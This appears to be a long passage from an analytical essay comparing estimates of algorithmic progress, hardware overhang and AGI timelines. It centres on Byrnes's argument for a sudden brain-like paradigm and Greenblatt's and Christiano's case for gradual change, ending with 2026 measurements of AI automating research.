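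The larger numbers in the table are very uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the curve across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Their first version, in November 2025, extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP and found a saving of more than 20,000-fold, enough to explain almost the whole gain. The 3,360-fold figure comes from their revision a year later. They also note that researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers but hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve predicts.

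Growth in scale cannot explain everything, either. Ho observes that LLMs improved a great deal in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely cause.

### How much comes from better data?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of the progress people credit to algorithms comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and evaluated it on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes reduced it by a factor of about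 15, or 1.57 per year, which is less than the product of the separate savings.

These numbers may not hold for large models. Patel and Han think careful selection of training text matters most when a model is small and can't store much. They also think many design changes were valuable mainly because they kept the training of very large models from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

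Some data improvements also move compute elsewhere. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

### Byrnes's account

Byrnes concludes from this evidence that LLM learning algorithms have improved rather little. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he accepts that the transformer made a huge difference and the Chinchilla correction also helped. He guesses that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have made it at most ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows up to a threefold gain for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold for the small changes Gundlach and colleagues studied, and twofold for tricks they left out.

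Byrnes puts other gains in separate categories. Programmers have made LLMs run better on particular chips, but these gains are limited because a chip can't do useful work more than 100 percent of the time. Better data has clearly helped. So have methods for handling long documents, though he doesn't know by how much. He counts training models to reason at length as a new ability rather than a gain in efficiency.

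Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its programmers may have to work hard just to keep them all busy. Counting that work as algorithmic progress, and the extra chips as more compute, would exaggerate the total. Byrnes admits that he has never trained an LLM and that Amodei knows far more about it.

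As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small program for training language models by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison with GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. By January 2026, nanochat could train a model that scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests in three hours, for about $73. That is a 600-fold reduction, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

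| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP, and together they give a factor of 40. The FLOP counts fit this fairly well. nanochat's documentation lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the run. By Karpathy's description, OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 chips for a week, which at full speed would be about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 55 times as much. So most of the 600-fold saving in dollars did not come from using fewer operations. The split between algorithms and data is Byrnes's guess, and nobody has tested it.

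Commenters on the essay thought Byrnes had left out too much. One listed about 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon that might by itself halve the compute needed. In response, Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain from the core algorithm from 3–5x to 10x. Another commenter argued that reasoning training does count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one that hasn't had it. Epoch AI has estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more training compute, although they also took more compute to run.

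A third example shows how hard it is to separate algorithms from data. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter who raised it saw no obvious explanation in the published design and took the result as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books.

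### Catching up at 60-fold a year

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten tests, Scher drew a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached that score with the least compute. A weighted average of the lines gives a fall of nearly 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. Scher's own forecast is lower than the 60-fold figure, at about 20-fold a year with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

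Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the earlier model's outputs. Scher includes models trained this way because anyone trying to catch up can do the same.

Critics object most to the method's instability. Its estimates of yearly improvement ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the score chosen. In Ho's example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would compound to a gain of more than 200 millionfold, but it is more likely that Grok 4 was inefficient. Scher found that removing Grok 3 and another unusually large model reduced the average improvement from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

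Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for these tests, or because they use more compute on each answer. Scher compared two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later, took about an eleventh of the compute to train and scored higher. But it generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the same index, so extra inference compute offset part of the reduction in training compute. The critic who raised several of these problems still thought threefold a year was too low, and forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

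### How long would a thousandfold saving take?

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives a range of published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The lower figures from Byrnes and from Patel and Han widen the range further. If each rate continued, a thousandfold saving would take as long as shown below.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Years to a thousandfold saving |
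|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core learning algorithm only | 1.3-fold | 26 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 15 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 6.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 3 |
| Scher, catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 2.5 |

On the faster estimates, deep learning could match today's models with a thousandth of the compute, without a new paradigm. Something close to this may already have happened with GPT-4, the model Byrnes uses as his benchmark. In Scher's data, the compute needed for a score of 20, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. At the same rate, the reduction would have passed a thousandfold in mid-2026.

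Deep learning's progress would also shrink a rival's advantage. If a method that needs a thousandth of the compute deep learning uses today arrived in four years, it would still be about 350 times more efficient than deep learning at Byrnes's rate of progress, but only about 16 times more efficient at the 2024 Epoch AI rate. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, deep learning would by then be ten times more efficient than the new method.

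However, these savings are for matching what some model can already do. Byrnes predicts that the first brain-like AGI will do things no LLM can do, with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Distillation cannot produce such a saving, because it needs a more capable model to learn from.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer with a small, fixed compute budget should expect much smaller gains from better algorithms than the averages imply. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years. A thousandfold reduction at a fixed scale would then probably require another change as large as the transformer.

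Their results also make such a change more plausible. They estimate that transformers and later improvements need over a thousand times less compute than LSTMs at a scale close to Byrnes's forecast of 2 × 10²² FLOP. If that estimate is roughly right, deep learning has already had one reduction in compute of the size he predicts, mostly from a change in network design. In small experiments, the reduction was less than tenfold.

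Byrnes thinks ordinary improvements to the learning algorithm are far too slow to cut compute a thousandfold soon, and that doing so would take a new paradigm. Gains from better data would not help the paradigm he envisions much, because he expects brain-like AGI to get its abilities from its own learning and thinking rather than from carefully prepared text.

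## Would a far cheaper method lead to a sudden jump in AI capability?

If a new paradigm needed thousands of times less compute than LLMs, its developers could immediately use far more hardware than it required, because enormous data centres built for LLMs would already exist. Researchers call this surplus a compute overhang, or hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that a new method can suddenly use much more effectively.

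Byrnes expects the next paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to producing artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, within two years. His main critics agree that a mature version could be powerful while using very little compute, but they doubt that the first useful version will be.

### Where the idea of an overhang came from

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented the argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, at a philosophy conference in 2010. Moravec and others had predicted human-level AI from the falling price of hardware. By Shulman and Sandberg's summary, they expected the software to follow within about two decades once computers as powerful as the brain were cheap. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if writing the software turned out to be the harder part.

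*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) explains why Shulman and Sandberg thought the answer depends on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little capacity left for extra copies, so the AI population can then grow only as fast as people build chips. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving long after they become powerful enough to run a human-level AI. When somebody writes the program, its owners can run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AI would arrive either early and gradually or late and suddenly, and that it was hard to make a coherent case for a late, gradual arrival.

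Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* placed such arguments in a more general formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance, because developers can improve the AI just by giving it more chips.

LLMs resemble the gradual case. Their developers already train them on some of the largest clusters in the world, so they have little unused capacity. A paradigm that needed far less compute would bring the overhang back, but only if even its first version needed little. Human-level software that arrived late and needed 10,000 times as much compute as a brain could still lead to gradual change.

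### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose Byrnes is right that training an AGI takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's total, and somebody trains one on 100,000 H100s. Each chip has a 16-bit peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that, the training time is

2 × 10²² / (100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 500 seconds

or a little over eight minutes. If one copy then needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper bound for the brain, the cluster's peak capacity is enough for

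100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ / 10¹⁴ ≈ 1 million copies

At 40 percent use, it would be 400,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip for 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the training time and double the number of copies the cluster could run.

Such a cluster is no longer especially large. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. It also estimates that chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and were running by the end of March 2026. That stock roughly tripled during 2025. If it has kept growing at the same rate, it was equivalent to about 40 million H100s in early December 2026.

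Epoch AI's data on individual sites leads to a similar estimate. The 99 data centres it covers can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computers. The five largest have the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s per gigawatt, and at that ratio all 99 would have about 17 million. Epoch AI thinks its list covers 46 percent of the world's capacity, so the world total would be about 37 million, though its range for that percentage allows a total anywhere from 22 million to 57 million.

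By the same arithmetic, 40 million H100s could run about 400 million copies. Byrnes likewise expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of AGIs working at human speed.

Deep learning could also support that many copies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best LLMs. A new paradigm would change the world suddenly only if its copies could do much more than those agents.

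The chips are also already in use. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for LLM output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The owners of an AGI would therefore have to outbid existing users. At the 2025 compute price used earlier, one copy would cost about 24 cents an hour, so its owners could pay many times that rate if it did skilled work. But a million copies would cost $240,000 an hour. A small team could afford the training run, at about $13,000, but would need investors or a great deal of revenue to exploit the overhang.

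### What could break the example

*Parallel training.* At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a brain takes about six years to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP. Finishing in eight minutes would require learning 400,000 times faster. LLM developers greatly speed up training by having thousands of chips process different pieces of text at once and combining the resulting updates to the model. A brain-like learner's training may be harder to split up this way, because what it learns early on affects what it can understand and what it tries later.

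Byrnes assumes a speed-up of at least 100-fold. At 100-fold, six years of learning would take 23 days and could use only about 25 H100s at 40 percent utilization. The other 99,975 chips would not make that run faster, but they could train nearly 4,000 other versions at the same time, so the overhang would still speed up the search for a better design.

*Memory.* An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the cluster has 8 million GB. That is enough for 800,000 copies at 10 GB each, Byrnes's original estimate of what the cortex stores, but for only 80,000 at his later limit of 100 GB. If each copy needed a byte for every one of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, the cluster could hold 80. Copies of an LLM save memory by sharing one set of parameters, but copies of an AGI that kept learning on the job would soon differ, and each would need storage for whatever it had learned separately.

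The number of copies also depends on memory speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a well-known scenario about AI automating AI research, uses memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed to calculate how many research agents a company could run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its arithmetic capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. So an estimate of the number of copies based on total FLOP/s is rough, and could be too high or too low.

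*Experience.* A computer can replay recorded video at any speed, but an AI that learns by acting needs an environment that responds. Dreamer 4 needed nearly all of an H100 to simulate *Minecraft* for one player. That chip's peak speed is ten times what Byrnes allows for the learner, so simulating the environment could take more compute than running the learner. Some experience can't be simulated well, such as waiting days for customers to answer or testing a new drug for months. A million copies of the same AGI would also begin with the same knowledge and mistakes, so they would be less useful at first than a million people with different backgrounds.

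These limits make the eight-minute figure implausible. They do not rule out a jump, because Byrnes's argument works even if training takes weeks.

### Byrnes's case for a jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once a new paradigm is clearly relevant to AGI, reaching ASI will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A paradigm could show its relevance by, for example, helping with AI research, opening up a large new market or being visibly intelligent. Even at the top of Byrnes's range, 15 people could then reach ASI in two years. He contrasts this with the AI 2027 scenario, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

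Byrnes's main reason is the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he thinks the human cortex has and LLMs lack. Eight billion people have more or less the same brain design, and they can learn industrial design, or learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control, without a new one. He expects a single AGI design to be equally general, so developers would not need a separate research project for each skill.

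He also thinks the new paradigm will get little help from imitating people. An LLM learns to reproduce human writing, which makes it useful while it still has serious weaknesses. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which began with random moves and had to improve from there. He argues that most of the difficult research will be over by the time such a system can use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't. Developers could then improve it fairly easily by enlarging the network, running it faster, making it more curious, or letting copies pool what they have learned.

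Byrnes estimates that zero to two years would pass between the thresholds. The gap would be close to zero if a single training run crossed both, perhaps in the same week. He thinks a cautious team with a large lead and excellent secrecy could slow progress, but only by months.

None of this requires the AI to improve itself. AI 2027 also describes a rapid change, but one that depends on AI doing an enormous amount of research. In terms of Bostrom's formula, AI 2027 expects high recalcitrance and even higher optimization power, whereas Byrnes expects low recalcitrance once researchers have the right paradigm. He thinks self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

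His prediction of a sudden jump doesn't depend on the overhang either, since he expects the first ASI to train on something like ten H100s. The rest of the world's chips would mainly determine how much that ASI could do next.

### Does a simple core mean quick progress?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes's essay. He points out that the core of a modern LLM is also simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet researchers took many years to get from the basic idea to current systems. The brain looks considerably more complicated to him.

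Byrnes thinks LLMs are a poor guide to this question because he attributes much of their later improvement to data and compute. He also expects a "neuroscience overhang". Scientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, so once somebody understands in outline how it works, engineers could look up whatever they were missing. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely, at least before AI can automate AI research.

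Another commenter argued that the brain's method is probably a collection of improvements, perhaps 20, because evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away. Researchers who had found only some of these improvements might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take years.

Someone else answered that engineers copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might get nothing to work until they added the last piece, even though its inventors had improved it gradually. Byrnes gave a better answer, which is that a brain with half the improvements may have been very useful to an early mammal, but an AI with the abilities of an early mammal would attract little attention next to an LLM. The evolutionary argument makes it likely that partial versions will work, but it doesn't show that they will do anything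 people would pay for.

### Could developers add imitation?

Greenblatt doubts that a new paradigm would have to work without imitation. Almost any method can combine imitation with trial and error, and developers would have a strong incentive to combine them. They could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train an early brain-like system to imitate the best human data, even though no brain learns that way. The result might be useful well before the method was complete. They could also connect an early version to an LLM. Either way, the new method would strengthen existing AI for some time before overtaking it.

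Byrnes replies with an example. When Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If a device in her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations, Byrnes thinks she would learn less. Predicting what Bob would say is helpful, but Byrnes thinks it is a different process from automatically saying it. He also doubts that developers could usefully add parts of the brain's design to an LLM. He thinks the cortex is the part that matters, and LLM developers already use most of the other tricks he knows of, such as learning from errors in predicted reward.

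Greenblatt answers that imitation in LLMs is much more than repetition, since training an LLM on random collections of code improves its performance in many other settings. He adds that the brain's algorithm doesn't need to use such data directly, as long as developers find some way to benefit from it.

Past experience supports Greenblatt. GoogLeNet's designers took an idea from sparse networks and put it into ordinary deep learning, and LLM agents now use programs and proof checkers from symbolic AI. If the new paradigm has separable parts, somebody will probably try them in an LLM. Byrnes could still be right if the paradigm's essential part works only as a whole.

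### How wide is the human range?

Byrnes thinks AlphaZero was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled player but easy to take beyond it. Greenblatt says that chess and Go programs took many years to progress from the level of weak human players to that of world champions. Programs that used imitation and human rules of thumb also played Go fairly well before AlphaZero.

Greenblatt then estimates how much compute separates a skilled player from a strongly superhuman one. He measures ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely players' abilities vary. The skilled player is two standard deviations above the median, better than about 98 percent of players. The best of 100,000 to a million players would be about 4.5 above the median. Greenblatt defines strongly superhuman as three more than that, or 7.5, so the gap between the two players is 5.5 standard deviations.

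He estimates from AlphaZero's results that each tenfold increase in compute raised its level by perhaps two to four standard deviations, so he puts the total at roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects slower gains, of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, when AI matches the best people in other fields. Gaining the same 5.5 standard deviations would then take about 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times more compute.

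One of Greenblatt's data points looks more favorable to Byrnes. Between the 15th and 40th hours of a single training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warns that a run's learning curve can overstate the speed of progress, partly because developers change how quickly the network learns during the run. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was also larger and apparently needed more compute to reach the same levels.

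How long these increases would take depends on who has the chips. Suppose 2 × 10²² FLOP produces a skilled human-level AGI.

| Additional compute | Total (FLOP) | Ten H100s at full 16-bit speed | 100,000 H100s at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²² | 23 days | 8 minutes |
| 30-fold | 6 × 10²³ | 1.9 years | 4 hours |
| 300-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ | 19 years | 1.8 days |
| 40,000-fold | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2,600 years | 8 months |

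The last column again assumes that the training can use all the chips at once. If it can, needing 300 times more compute would delay a small team by many years but a large company by less than two days. So Greenblatt's estimate is a strong objection to ASI in a basement but a weak one to a sudden jump at a company with a big cluster. Even the small team could buy that much compute if it found an investor, since it would cost about $4 million at the 2025 price.

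### The first version may need a whole cluster

Greenblatt's most important objection is that the first version of the new paradigm will be inefficient. He describes an AI that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, but is already better than people at some tasks. Researchers would then have to make it as efficient as a brain, and he expects that to take a while.

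If a lifetime takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as in the discussion of his reply, such an AI would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would occupy the example cluster for about three months. If each copy also needed 1,000 times more compute to run, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the cluster could support about 1,000 copies instead of a million. A company with one such cluster would then have little overhang left. Further growth would require building or taking over more data centres, or improving the algorithm.

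AI could arrive late and gradually this way, a combination that Shulman and Sandberg found hard to defend. Greenblatt, the commenter cited earlier on the price of compute, expects big clusters to be well ahead of gaming cards for the same reason.

However, data centres have grown since he wrote. Colossus 2 could do the three-month run in about six days, and the world's estimated 40 million H100s could in principle support 400,000 of these inefficient copies. An early version 1,000 times less efficient than a brain would no longer use up the available hardware, provided its owner could get enough of it.

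### Christiano's argument for gradual change

Christiano makes a more general case for gradual progress that doesn't depend on LLMs. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will put it to use. Advantages such as size, speed and copying can make up for an early system's weaknesses. An AI that reasoned less well than a person might still be valuable if it worked 50 times faster. Developers would then already be using those advantages before AI reached human level, so the advantages wouldn't cause a jump afterwards. In Christiano's gradual scenario, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

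He also doubts that a far better method could remain undiscovered while so many people had reason to look for it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare but lists a few inventions that could have come earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

Byrnes's main answer is that a gradual path needs a lasting bottleneck. Christiano can say that copying, speed and size are each too easy to be that bottleneck, but then something else must be. That bottleneck must let the new paradigm do impressive things and still keep it from becoming ASI after hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes says he can't think of a bottleneck that would do both.

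Byrnes's critics have proposed two. Greenblatt proposes the efficiency of the algorithm, together with the time needed to build chips if the algorithm improves slowly. The commenter who argued from evolution proposes a series of separate discoveries, each hard to make. Both are plausible, and LLMs have had both. But nobody has invented the new method yet, so neither Byrnes nor his critics can show whether they would apply to it.

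Byrnes adds that a few intermediate stages would not make the change gradual if any single step was large. Even if AGIs of ordinary ability had worked throughout the economy for five years, a much more intelligent system could still overtake them all when it arrived.

### What they really disagree about

Byrnes and Greenblatt both accept that AI could greatly exceed the human brain, and Greenblatt thinks something like Byrnes's scenario is possible. They disagree mainly about the first version of the new paradigm that does something valuable LLMs can't. Byrnes expects it to be nearly finished and efficient, while Greenblatt expects it to be incomplete and expensive, with a long period of improvement ahead. They also disagree about whether the next paradigm will be brain-like. Greenblatt considers this less than 50 percent likely, even if the paradigm is very different from LLMs.

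Better LLMs raise the standard a new method must meet before anyone notices it, so it will probably be more advanced when it does get noticed. This supports Byrnes's side of the disagreement. But better LLMs also reduce how far AI as a whole would jump, because the world would already be using very capable systems.

Byrnes himself compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that, on this analogy, LLMs would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new paradigm would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people. This is very different from an ASI appearing in a basement in a world much like that of 2025.

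A new paradigm would now start out alongside AI that can contribute to difficult research, including research on the paradigm itself. In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a $1 million prize, as an example of a problem that remained unsolved despite large rewards. He also compared LLMs to Google and other research tools. By November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of the hypothesis, found with the help of AI.

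### Early signs

The two views lead to different expectations about the years before ASI.

| | Byrnes | Greenblatt and Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| First impressive version | Trains on a few chips | Needs a large cluster |
| Relationship to LLMs | Separate, and later replaces them | Developers combine the two |
| Commercial use before ASI | Little, perhaps some in robotics | Widespread, with growing investment |
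| After the first success | ASI within two years, possibly within weeks | A longer period of useful but limited systems |

Byrnes's view is harder to test in advance because he predicts few early signs. He expects the next paradigm, shortly before ASI, to look like probabilistic programming today, with a few good test results, some specialised uses and a small group of enthusiasts. Most methods that never become important also fit that description. For instance, HRM and TRM beat much larger LLMs on puzzles in 2025, which is compatible with his view but is no evidence that either will become an AGI. A lack of visible progress would not be evidence for or against his view either.

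The best evidence would come just after a new method first did valuable work that LLMs couldn't, when researchers could measure how much compute that work took and how quickly the amount fell. If the first version already ran on a few chips and kept getting better at unrelated tasks without further research, Byrnes would probably be right, and there might be only months left to act on the discovery. If it needed a whole data centre and took a year to become ten times more efficient, that would favour Greenblatt's view.

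## Would it bring human-level AI sooner?

A method that needs very little compute can still take a long time to arrive, because someone has to discover it first. Some gaming graphics cards that went on sale in 2022 are about as fast as Byrnes thinks an AGI requires, but nobody has yet trained an AGI on one.

### Two dates for each paradigm

A paradigm can produce human-level AI only after two dates have passed. The idea date is when researchers work out the method, and the compute date is when they can afford the computing power to use it. The paradigm arrives on the later of the two. If several paradigms could work, the first to arrive sets the date for human-level AI:

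arrival = min [ max(idea₁, compute₁), max(idea₂, compute₂), … ]

All the dates in this table are invented.

| Case | LLMs: idea date | LLMs: compute date | Cheap paradigm: idea date | Cheap paradigm: compute date | Human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap paradigm found early | 2029 | 2034 | 2031 | 2014 | 2031 |
| Cheap paradigm found late | 2029 | 2034 | 2045 | 2014 | 2034 |
| LLMs need little more compute | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 | 2014 | 2028 |
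| First version is inefficient | 2029 | 2034 | 2031 | 2033 | 2033 |

In the first case, LLM developers know what to build by 2029 but have to wait five years for large enough data centres. The low-compute paradigm doesn't require that wait, so its discovery in 2031 brings human-level AI forward by three years. In the second and third cases, it doesn't change the date, because LLMs reach human level first. The last case follows Greenblatt's expectation that the first version of the new paradigm will need a lot of compute, which removes most of the gain.

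If the compute for a method is already affordable, making it cheaper only moves the date it became affordable further into the past. Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP would have cost about $13,000 at the 2025 price used earlier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so $1 million would have bought 2 × 10²² FLOP in about 2014. A new method that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would not have to wait for cheaper compute either, since several companies can already afford a training run of that size.

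When enough compute becomes available matters much more for a very demanding method. Suppose a method needed 10³⁰ FLOP, the lifetime total for a brain at Carlsmith's outer limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, developers would reach 10³⁰ in about five and a half years. If algorithms also became three times more efficient each year, it would take about three years.

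A low compute requirement could also help people find the method sooner, because more of them can afford to experiment. Byrnes thinks progress towards AGI depends mainly on researchers who test new ideas on toy models, which takes few chips. But if experiments need so few chips, many people have been able to look for the method for a decade or more without finding it, which suggests it is hard to find.

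### Where the forecasts differ

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares several kinds of forecast. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate trends in compute put AGI in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The compute models mostly estimate a compute date, so they can easily miss a paradigm whose compute date has already passed.

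Byrnes forecasts only when someone will discover the idea behind the next paradigm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he wrote in June 2025 that the paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. He added a note to another part of the essay in July 2026 but did not change this range.

He defends the early end by pointing out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Their developers also had to build huge data centres and train a large workforce, and he expects the next paradigm to need neither. He doubts a date before 2030 because of his own impression of how far researchers have got. He also accepts that reverse-engineering the brain could take more than 25 years.

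Yarrow Bouchard starts from the same weakness in current AI but reaches a very different forecast. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and that more data and compute will not give LLMs this ability. Many skills, such as psychotherapy, have few recordings to learn from, and people in most jobs have to adapt as circumstances change. Bouchard first put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and later put the chance before the end of 2034 at well under 1 in 5,000.

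Even if Bouchard is right about scaling, the argument covers only one paradigm. A total chance of 1 in 5,000 over nine years leaves at most 1 in 45,000 a year for discovering a better method. Yet Bouchard also writes that the missing knowledge might come soon or might take much more than a century. Even an average wait of 1,000 years would imply a chance of nearly 1 percent in nine years, about 45 times Bouchard's upper limit. Byrnes's wide range better fits not knowing when the discovery will come.

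The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, expects the current approach to AI to succeed very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

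If they are right, a low-compute paradigm would bring human-level AI sooner only if someone discovered it and made it work within about a year. Even the early end of Byrnes's range would be too late.

Their forecast has moved quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. The largest reason for the change in November was a new estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Before that estimate, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November.

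Lifland and colleagues checked the new forecast with several methods, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same estimate or extend other recent trends at Anthropic.

### Could today's AI find the new paradigm?

The estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute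 to AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. When METR included models from all developers, it found only a 1.4-fold acceleration. Anthropic may have gained more from AI than its competitors, or its earlier scores may have been too low.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents could complete without help about 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

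Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with long timelines should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By its own measure, Anthropic was already about halfway to that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

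Byrnes expected much less from LLMs. He predicted that they would help researchers find the next paradigm only as search engines and programming toolkits do, and would never become autonomous researchers. The measurements from 2026 count against this, because they show LLMs leading a quarter of a company's research projects.

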